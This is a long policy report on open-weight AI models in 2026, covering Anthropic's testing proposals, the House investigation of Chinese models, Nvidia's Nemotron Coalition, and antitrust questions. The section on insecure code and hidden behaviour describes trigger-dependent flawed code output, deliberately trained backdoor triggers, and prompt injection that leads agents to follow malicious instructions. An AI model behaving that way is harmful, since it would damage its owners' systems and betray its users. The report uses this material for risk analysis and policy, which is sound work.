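The Next Web also found an awkward precedent in Anthropic's response to the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had called the order disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability in question. Supporters of open weights make much the same argument against restricting Chinese models. In the worked example's terms, Anthropic was claiming that *r* was small.

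The Next Web replied on Anthropic's behalf that the company wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled, which is different from giving away the weights. The publication judged this reply coherent but extremely convenient. The reply answers the charge that Anthropic was inconsistent about control. But if the same capability is already easy to obtain, that still counts in favour of an open model too.

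A uniform test could also favour closed models. Anthropic's framework would have evaluators judge a model as deployed, with its active safeguards. A closed model would get credit for its filters, but an open model could not get the same credit because users can switch its filters off. A closed model might therefore pass while an open one with identical abilities failed. Amodei could oppose a blanket ban on open weights even as his proposed tests blocked most open releases at the frontier.

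Supporters of testing can reply that the two results would reflect a real difference in risk. That is a good reply if someone independent sets the pass mark. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly says in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that AI labs should not calibrate the thresholds alone.

Testing also has supporters with other interests. Z.ai depends on open models, yet under its framework it would suspend the release of any that crossed a red line. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called for mandatory testing of cutting-edge models the week before Amodei's statement.

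### Misuse and theft of closed models

The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that keeping a model closed does not prevent all harm. OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem, according to Mishcon de Reya.

Amodei's July proposal covers closed models, but testing before release would not have prevented this incident, because it happened during a test inside the company. His November principles come closer to addressing such incidents. Stanton reports that they would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or deploys one internally, and would let the government block internal use as well as public release.

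Thieves could also take a closed model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A stolen model could carry the same risks as a published one, and the thieves would have no reputation to protect. Withholding a model therefore preserves the choice of whether to publish it only if the developer can keep the weights secure, which Anthropic's framework would require.

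Mishcon de Reya thinks that keeping weights closed may gain time but will not change the long-term outcome, because capability spreads. Supporters of testing can accept this if defenders use the time well. For example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models so that they can find and repair flaws. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind leading systems. Large organisations would have to make many of their repairs within that time.

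### Small developers and the exemption

Mishcon de Reya notes that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. In his June essay, he says Anthropic favoured transparency rules at first because earlier legislation might have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. He thinks the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview have since made the risks clear enough for binding rules.

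To spare small developers, Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3, would cross the computing threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Most universities and start-ups would fall well short of the revenue and spending thresholds.

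Mishcon de Reya thinks exemptions should be based on capability. Tse and colleagues also want lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, for models well below the frontier. But Anthropic's financial criterion measures a company's size, which is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A small firm that trained a dangerous model cheaply could publish it without the required tests, and nobody could recall it.

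Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later. Such a threshold would cover the small firm, but someone would first have to test its model to see whether it met the threshold. A short screening test could limit that burden if only the models that performed well on it needed the full evaluation.

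## The case for restricting Chinese open models

Anthropic's proposed rules would treat large developers alike, regardless of country. Others think the country matters most. They argue that a Chinese open-weight model is riskier than an equally capable American one because its developer answers to the Chinese government and trained the model under that government's censorship. The most detailed case from Congress is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published on 20 November.

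### The House investigation

The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened their investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. In July they wrote to DoorDash, a food-delivery company, and acknowledged that Chinese models can be cheaper, easier to customise and competitive in ability (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Over seven months the committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies, companies and academics.

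Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, all use Chinese models for substantial work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. An assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built its own coding model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an independent developer worked it out. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only uses that cost at least $5,000 in computing.

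The committees also reported that 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Tom Uren's (2026) article on their report. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, according to Bot Mutiny, and the best American open model ranked tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

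OpenRouter's figure could be too low or too high. The committees warn that such data may "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because the data leave out companies that run the weights themselves. But the data also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter's customers shop around for models, so Chinese models' share among American businesses as a whole may be much lower.

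The price figure is a maximum, and it compares prices per token rather than per completed task. If the cheaper model needed three times as many tokens for the same job, a thirtyfold price advantage would shrink to tenfold. Uren notes that the committees did not estimate what it costs companies to run the models on their own infrastructure.

The chairmen compare Chinese open models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which spread through rural America because it was affordable and worked. The House Intelligence Committee warned against the equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than the equipment, since anyone can download one, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

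Supporters of restrictions worry about data, censorship, insecure code and dependence. Some of these concerns apply only when a customer uses a Chinese company's own service, while others remain even when the customer runs the weights on a machine in the United States.

### Data sent to China

It is reasonable to worry that the Chinese state could obtain data from people who use a Chinese developer's app or API, because their requests go to that developer. Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that China's National Intelligence Law requires such companies to assist the state. The House Select Committee on China concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek passed Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*.

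The concern that Chinese developers could hand over user data doesn't apply to a copy of a model that runs entirely on American hardware. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* quotes Moolenaar warning at the start of the investigation that the developers could hand over data "they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere". But the committees later found that Airbnb ran its Qwen models on a provider's infrastructure in the United States. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one.

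Even some supporters of restrictions accept this point. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, grants that a local copy sends no data to China. Weights can't send data by themselves. Data could leak only if the owner gave the model tools, such as email or a web browser, and the model misused them.

### Censorship

A model learns censorship in training, so anyone who downloads its weights gets the censorship too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures this by asking a model about sensitive subjects and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agree with. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points, but its answers in English agreed with only 7 percent. CAISI found the model minimally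 censored in Spanish and Arabic.

Just Security reports that Chinese models run locally have denied the Tiananmen Square massacre or presented Beijing's territorial claims as settled. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 also distorted facts about the Baltic states. The Just Security article adds that the bias is deepening with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Chinese. But CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as "relatively uncensored" in English.

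The owner of a local copy can reduce the censorship by fine-tuning. Perplexity, an American search company, did this to DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and published the altered weights. Most users will not do this, so censorship is a serious concern for search engines, schools and news summaries, particularly in Chinese. It hardly matters for tasks such as sorting repair complaints.

### Insecure code and hidden behaviour

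A model could also harm its owner by making mistakes that are hard to notice. Just Security cites an experiment in which the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code. When the prompts mentioned topics that the Party considers sensitive, the likelihood of severe security flaws rose by as much as half. A model that normally produced such flaws in 20 programs out of 100, for example, would then produce them in as many as 30.

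DeepSeek may not have planted the flaws, since training a model to avoid certain subjects might disturb its other work when those subjects come up. The practical effect may also be small, because few programmers mention Tibet when they ask for code. But CrowdStrike's experiment shows that a model can behave differently after a trigger that an ordinary test would never include. Someone could train such a trigger into a model deliberately, and a buyer can't find it by reading the weights.

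Another weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Agents, programs that let a model take actions by itself, are especially exposed. DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Prompt injection and insecure code affect local copies as much as hosted ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release.

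Uren finds the committees "a bit handwavy" here. They warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, but the same is true of any AI system. He thinks companies should take precautions wherever a model comes from, and DoorDash's answers suggest that it takes them. The company treats the model's output as untrusted and accepts only secure file formats, which prevent hidden code from running when a file is loaded. It also checks each file's cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint. A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed since publication, but not that the original was safe.

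Buyers can't do all of this checking alone, and large hosts don't necessarily do it for them. Microsoft has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight models, and leaves the assessment to the customer, according to its documentation as quoted by Just Security.

### Dependence on the next version

A company with its own copy of a model can't suddenly lose access to it, but it still relies on the developer for the next version. If Moonshot stopped publishing, Kimi K3 would keep working but would gradually fall behind newer models.

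The committees say Beijing is seeking this kind of dependence. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described combining cheap exports with ties that are hard to break. State investment funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. Developers' terms are also getting stricter, and some new licences, including Kimi K3's, require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

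Fedasiuk reports that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Chinese companies are competing for wide adoption, while American companies are competing to build the most capable system. He argued that cheap Chinese models undercut the market for American AI services and weaken American leverage.

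This growth may not follow a single plan. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds a wide range of actors behind China's open models, with different commercial strategies and uncertain prospects of profit. But Beijing could still exploit dependence on these models, even if it did not plan it.

The comparison with Huawei supports the worry about dependence better than the fear of spying. According to Lawfare, no one has publicly confirmed that a state used a Huawei backdoor for espionage, but the dependence itself gave China power. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove the equipment and then had to add another $3 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later.

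Models are usually much easier to replace than Huawei equipment. Bot Mutiny reports that DoorDash told the committees it could move most uses to other models almost immediately, though one model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. A company that has few such systems and knows where they are has little reason to fear similar trouble. But if customers abandon American open models in the meantime, companies may have nothing comparable to switch to.

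### The dispute over distillation

Critics also accuse Chinese developers of using distillation to build on American models without permission. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model and trains another on the answers. By choosing the prompts, the developer can teach the new model particular skills, such as programming. CNAS (2026) notes in a separate report that companies often use distillation legitimately. Black Forest Labs used it to make smaller versions of its own image generator, and OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers.

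In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of stealing from American laboratories on an "industrial scale". According to Just Security, he later said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

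The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the FBI accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run large distillation campaigns against American models, probably with their government's awareness.

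Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because most of the evidence is in the American companies' account logs. Even if the claims are all true, they don't establish how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The committees say much of China's apparent progress depends on it. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, similarly told Congress that shortages of money, talent and chips push China towards illegitimate methods. But Luong credits China's open ecosystem with letting its laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite a shortage of computing power.

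The timing also limits what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. The government had forced the model offline, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. It could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but it could hardly have built a 2.8-trillion-parameter base model from them in a few weeks.

July's open letter defended distillation as an ordinary engineering technique. The chairmen agree that it can be legitimate. They object to fraudulent accounts, proxy networks that hide where requests come from, and breaches of the provider's terms, Business Standard reports. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that AI companies tolerate distillation for training smaller, less advanced systems, but their terms forbid using it to replicate a leading model without permission.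 Most of the disagreement is therefore about how a developer got a model's answers and what it did with them. It is harder to judge a paying customer who uses an honest account but breaks the terms.

Proof of illicit distillation would be a good reason to punish the developer, but it would not by itself show that the resulting model endangers Airbnb or its guests. A copied model may, however, lack the original's safeguards.

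### Bans, labels and disclosure

The committees made 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. The Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and the committees would extend that policy to other Chinese developers, with a narrow process for waivers. Ordinary companies could still use Chinese models under these bans.

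For the wider economy, the committees want both a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Moonshot without the help of an independent developer.

The Trump administration has considered a similar measure. In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to the report in The Straits Times, officials hoped to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would lead to a formal rule. On 20 November, Reuters still described the plan as under consideration (*SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing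 out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*, The Standard).

Disclosure would tell customers where a model came from, but not whether it was dangerous. Just Security calls such labels meaningless without thorough public evaluations. Disclosure might still change companies' behaviour. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". But SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops the competing Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to switch.

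### Whether restrictions would help

The committees' own evidence supports Lambert and Amodei's point that a ban on American business use would not stop attackers. The committees describe breaches at several South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Barring Airbnb or DoorDash from using Chinese models would not have prevented those breaches. The committees also cite tests showing that a model from Z.ai can build complete cyber exploits by itself, but that ability would be just as dangerous in an American company's open model.

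This reply doesn't address the worries about censorship, insecure code and dependence, because legitimate users face those risks. A restriction could protect a power company from a flawed model even if criminals kept using it.

Cost is a better objection to a broad ban, because companies would have to give up models that are often far cheaper. The committees concede that no American open model matches them on price and performance. Bot Mutiny quotes a reply from Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who said that companies always ignore security in pursuit of "a lower front end cost". He may be right about their motives, but a company that can replace a model almost immediately loses little by waiting for evidence of harm. Early restrictions make more sense for sensitive systems and for models that would take months to remove.

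Just Security warns that this boundary is unstable, since a start-up's code may end up with a defence contractor. But it says a rushed ban is "bound to fail", partly because the ban would look arbitrary without published evidence. It recommends testing Chinese models, then setting standards for all models, and only then restricting those that fall short. It estimates that a capable CAISI that regularly evaluated Chinese models would cost $60 million a year.

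A better American open model would give companies a reason to switch voluntarily. The committees propose a national programme that would offer developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and government customers. It would also give them "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, which could amount to authorised distillation. Uren jokes that lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic will hate this provision, but thinks the programme is the best idea in the report.

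Uren wrote that Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab had published open models, but that Chinese models were better. Amazon released Ergo soon afterwards, but Raschka still ranked it behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. A competitive American model would reduce dependence on China and give users an alternative to Beijing's censorship, but it would not prevent misuse.

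## The Nemotron Coalition and whether open models spread economic power

The House committees wanted Washington to help American companies build better open models. Nvidia had begun a private effort of that kind eight months earlier, when it announced the Nemotron Coalition at its GTC conference in San Jose on 16 March 2026. Members of the coalition, all AI companies, would share data, research and expertise to build open models at the frontier. The July letter claimed that open weights would strengthen competition and spread the benefits of AI widely. The coalition is a good test of that claim because Nvidia, which leads it, already dominates the market for AI chips.

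### The founding labs and their first model

Eight companies joined Nvidia at the start. Nvidia (2026) set out what it expected from each of them:

| Member | Main business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Image and video models | Skills with images and other media besides text |
| Cursor | A programming tool | Performance requirements from real use, and datasets for evaluation |
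| LangChain | Software for building agents | Reliable use of tools and reasoning over long tasks |
| Mistral AI | Language models | Frontier model development, including joint work on the first base model |
| Perplexity | AI search | Experience in building accessible, high-performing systems |
| Reflection AI | Open models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | AI for Indian languages | Language models that suit particular countries, especially for speech |
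| Thinking Machines Lab | Models and a fine-tuning service | Collaboration on data |

Some of these contributions are concrete. Cursor, for example, can see where models fail at real programming work and turn those failures into tests. Perplexity and Reflection offered little more than general expertise. Nvidia wrote only that members "may contribute", and they all continue to develop their own models and products.

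The coalition's first project is a base model that Nvidia and Mistral are developing on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's cloud computing service. The other members supply data, evaluations and specialist knowledge for the model's later training. Nvidia promised to publish the model and to build its Nemotron 4 family on it.

H Company, NAVER Cloud, Nous Research and Prime Intellect also joined in June. In December, Nvidia added two cybersecurity partners and announced six more software and data partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*.

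### What Nvidia had published by December

As of early December 2026, nobody outside the project could download a Nemotron 4 model. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that Nemotron 4 Super, a model for agents, would come out in early 2027. A larger model called Ultra and a cheaper one called Lightning are to follow. In August, employees told The Information that the largest Nemotron 4 model would have at least a trillion parameters and might be ready by late autumn, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models*. Nvidia did not confirm those details.

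Nvidia claims that Nemotron 4 Super generates text up to five times faster than other models in its class. No independent evaluation exists because the model isn't available yet, according to Infobae's *Nvidia lanzará en 2027 Nemotron 4, una IA de código abierto* (2026).

Nemotron 3 is available, but Nvidia (2025) announced the family, in sizes called Nano, Super and Ultra, three months before the coalition formed. The largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, came out on 4 June 2026 with "contributions from the Nemotron Coalition", according to Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents*. The launch announcement did not break these contributions down by member, so it gives little idea of how much the coalition improved the model.

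Ultra has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). It combines attention, the usual method of handling text, with Mamba layers. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes more computation as a document gets longer. Mamba layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size. Nvidia's model card (2026) lists eight H100 chips as enough to run Ultra, whereas the weights of Kimi K3 alone would fill the memory of twenty.

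Nvidia published much more than the weights. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data, the recipes and the reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks on which the model earned rewards). The licence is OpenMDW 1.1. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the smaller Nemotron 3 Super a score of 83 on its Openness Index, behind only models from Ai2, an American non-profit, and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi.

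Nemotron's performance is less exceptional. In June, Ultra scored 47.7 on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis calculates from several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis had worked with Nvidia to test Ultra before its release. The next-best American open-weight model outside the Nemotron family, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 39.2, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 33.3. But Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 53.9, and Moonshot released the much larger Kimi K3 the following month. By December, Raschka ranked Amazon's Ergo first among American open models.

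### Who decides whether to publish

Nvidia controls the release of Nemotron models. The legal notice at the end of its March announcement leaves the development, release and timing of the products described to the company's "sole discretion". Companies often include such wording to avoid liability for delays. But the announcement also gives the coalition's other members no vote or veto, and Nvidia owns both the product line and the computing service it uses to train the shared model.

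The chief executive of LangChain, a coalition member, said it would rigorously evaluate the models' capabilities and help developers observe how agents behave. Misha Laskin, chief executive of Reflection, another member, said the coalition would build "frontier open and safe models". Neither promise included worst-case testing, in which evaluators remove a model's safeguards before measuring what it can do. The announcements in March and June set no level of danger above which the coalition would withhold a model.

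Individual members may have stricter policies. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes starting with a monitored API and widening access, up to a full release, only as the evidence supports it. The coalition has not announced that it will follow this policy. Nvidia's safety tools help only users who choose to run them. The published tools include a 4-billion-parameter model that sorts content into 23 safety categories, and in December Nvidia announced a set of risk tests for companies.

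### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia also leads the Open Secure AI Alliance, which it launched on 27 July 2026. The two groups are easy to confuse, and The Indian Express called the alliance a "coalition" in its article on Nemotron 4. The Nemotron Coalition builds language models, while the alliance's members contribute open tools and findings that help companies secure AI agents. Alliance members don't need to train a model to take part.

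The alliance is also much larger, with over 120 member organisations by Nvidia's count in August. They included the cloud providers AWS and Microsoft, the network and security companies Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and open-source organisations such as Red Hat and the Linux Foundation, as well as Hugging Face and IBM. The members agree that defenders need capable open tools. Joining doesn't commit a company to publishing its own model or show that anyone else's model is safe to publish.

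### How competition between hosts lowers prices

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that hosts selling the same open model can undercut one another, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The developer of a closed model still competes with other models, but it doesn't have to worry that another company will sell the same model for less.

Nemotron 3 Ultra shows how the sums work. DeepLearning.AI gives its median price as $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.60 per million output tokens. Suppose customers send three tokens for every one they receive. For each million output tokens, a host then earns

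3 × $0.60 + $2.60 = $4.40.

The host also needs chips. Lambert's estimate for running Mythos implies a rental price of about $100 a day for each H100, so eight would cost about $800 a day, or $33 an hour. To cover that, the host must produce about 7.6 million output tokens an hour, or 2,100 a second. If each customer received text at the roughly 183 tokens a second that DeepLearning.AI gives for Ultra, the host would need about a dozen customers at once to break even.

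Now suppose the chips can produce 4,000 output tokens a second when they are busy, an invented but convenient figure. The host's rental cost falls to

$33.33 ÷ 14.4 million tokens = $2.31 per million tokens.

At the current price, the host keeps nearly half of its revenue after paying for chips. A rival with the same files could charge $3.50 instead of $4.40 and still make money. The price could keep falling until it barely covered chips, staff and other running costs.

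Hosts can cut costs further by compressing the weights so that the model uses less memory. This saves little if the compressed model writes longer answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports tests in which compression to roughly five bits per weight changed the average answer length by at most 2.3 percent.

If the machine in the example is busy only half the time, its cost rises to $4.62 per million output tokens, and the host loses money at the current price. Large cloud companies can keep their machines busy more easily because they have many customers and can switch chips between jobs. Open weights remove the model developer's monopoly, but competition among hosts may still favour the biggest ones.

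### Why a chip seller wants cheap models

Cheap models can increase demand for Nvidia's chips, because customers need chips to run the models. Economists call such products complements, meaning that when one becomes cheaper, people tend to buy more of the other.

Suppose a closed service charges $10 for a job that uses $3 of computing, and a company hosting an open model charges $4 for the same job, using the same amount of computing. If the lower price leads a customer to run two jobs instead of one, the customer's bill falls from $10 to $8, while spending on computing rises from $3 to $6. The customer and the chip seller both gain at the expense of the closed model's developer.

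This works for Nvidia only if usage grows enough. If the open model were small enough to do the job with $1 of computing, customers would have to run three times as many jobs for their spending on computing to stay at $3. Nvidia evidently expects strong growth. It also benefits from having many customers instead of a few very large ones, which could bargain harder or design their own chips, as Google does.

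Nvidia also has a defensive reason for releasing Nemotron. Chinese developers increasingly design their open models to run on other chips, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, another DeepLearning.AI article. DeepSeek has reportedly trained a forthcoming model entirely on Huawei's chips and software. Developers who adopt such models may no longer need Nvidia's chips or CUDA, the software used to program them, and Nemotron gives those developers a reason to stay with Nvidia. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 at a time of tighter export controls and falling rental prices for AI chips in some parts of the world.

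The published files suit Nvidia's hardware particularly well. Nvidia recommends running Ultra in NVFP4, its own 4-bit number format, and the model card lists only Nvidia chips as minimum hardware. The licence allows people to adapt the model for other processors, but they would have to do the work themselves. Customers therefore depend less on any one model provider but still depend on Nvidia.

### Who pays for training

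If competition drives prices down to the cost of running a model, nothing is left to pay for training it. A developer that publishes its weights therefore needs another source of money, such as Nvidia's chip sales. Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* reports that Nvidia said in its November earnings call that it had committed more than $100 billion to its own data-centre and cloud capacity over the next five years, and that an increasing share would go towards training open models. That averages over $20 billion a year, though Nvidia didn't say how much would go to Nemotron.

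Other developers get the money from other sources. Amazon rents out computers that customers can use to run Ergo. Moonshot can claim a share of what large hosts earn from Kimi K3 through separate agreements with them. Start-ups can spend investors' money for a while, and some Chinese developers receive state support.

An open model's users therefore depend on its sponsor's business plan. This became obvious in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and then returned 11 days later. His departure led supporters of open models to ask whether Nvidia would stay committed to them, Mint reports. The White House helped bring him back because it considered him an important defender of open models, according to a Reuters report cited by Infobae. The supply of future American open models is still quite concentrated if one executive's resignation can cast doubt on it.

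A sponsor of open models can change course, as Meta has. Its Llama models were once the best-known American open-weight models, but it now keeps some models closed while publishing others, such as Muse Glimmer. Llama's users can keep the files they have, but few could afford to train a replacement.

### Where the power goes

Companies that build applications benefit most directly from open weights, which give them an alternative to closed providers and so let them bargain. On 1 July, Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, complained that pricing AI by the token had "gone completely wrong". Palantir was expanding a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for American government agencies, as AI Central's *Cui Bono* recounts. Later that month, a group representing 179 start-ups told the White House that American companies' commercial survival depended on access to foreign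 open models.

But most of them will probably use both kinds of model. Perplexity's software sends some tasks to fine-tuned open models and others to proprietary ones. *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, by Kari Briski, Nvidia's vice-president in charge of generative AI software, quotes Huang at GTC: "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open." If customers use open models for routine work and proprietary ones for the hardest tasks, OpenAI and Anthropic lose pricing power over the routine work but keep much of it over the rest.

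Large cloud companies can profit from both open and closed models. Microsoft signed the July letter and owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI. Amazon publishes Ergo, and its stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A customer that switches from a closed model to an open one may well keep paying the same cloud company.

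Nvidia already had a strong position in making chips and training models, and its purchase of Hugging Face, which it confirmed in September, gives it one in distributing models too. Briski says Nvidia was already the largest contributor of models and data to the site. As owner, it could affect which models people see first, which chips the site's tools support best and which models stay available. Developers can post their models elsewhere, and Nvidia also distributes Nemotron through ModelScope, a Chinese site. But developers go to Hugging Face because so many others use it, so a rival site would have trouble replacing it.

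Open weights helped Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, compete with much larger laboratories, because it could start from Moonshot's base model instead of paying to train its own. But they couldn't stop SpaceX from buying the company in August. The deal put a founding member of the Nemotron Coalition under the control of a frontier developer. Nvidia still listed Cursor as a member that month.

Open weights have therefore spread the power to set prices and build products much more than the power to train frontier models. An economy with many hosts and application companies is less concentrated than one where everyone buys from three labs. But if those hosts and companies all need Nvidia's chips and one of a few cloud providers, much of the profit can still go to a few companies.

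### Cooperation between competitors

The members of the Nemotron Coalition compete with one another, and American law limits what competitors may agree to do. Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", as Lawfare explains. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of their justification. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

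A joint project to build and publish a model seems relatively safe by this standard. It gives customers another product, and the members remain free to sell their own. The risk would grow if the members used the project to exchange information about prices or agreed to hold back competing models.

An agreement to slow down is harder to defend. In September, Amodei called on laboratories to pace the development of frontier models so that safety research could catch up. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see such a deal as a promise among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but it would only partly cover the participants.

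Companies also lack official guidance on working together. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew guidelines that had described kinds of collaboration they were unlikely to challenge. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central. Just Security reports that employees at leading developers often say their lawyers' fear of antitrust law is a central reason the companies don't cooperate more. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Lawfare suggests they may have feared scrutiny if they shared unreleased ones.

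*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that laboratories could avoid a race to the bottom on safety by working together. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow this. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. It might do so, AI Central explains, because a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can reach the market. Closed laboratories could agree on a threshold that open models are unlikely to meet, and so remove their cheapest competition. If they sincerely believed the threshold was necessary, the harm to competition would be harder to detect.

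### The Manhattan Institute's proposed trade

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, propose giving the laboratories their antitrust protection in return for open models. The institute's *New Policy Memo* summarises their memo. Laboratories that claimed the safe harbour could cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation, but they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

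The schedule is meant to let businesses plan around the next release, which they can't do when American companies publish open models only when it suits them. American licences also tend to be stricter. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 percent of Chinese models carry the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29 percent of American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. Regular American releases would give developers more reason to choose American models over Chinese ones.

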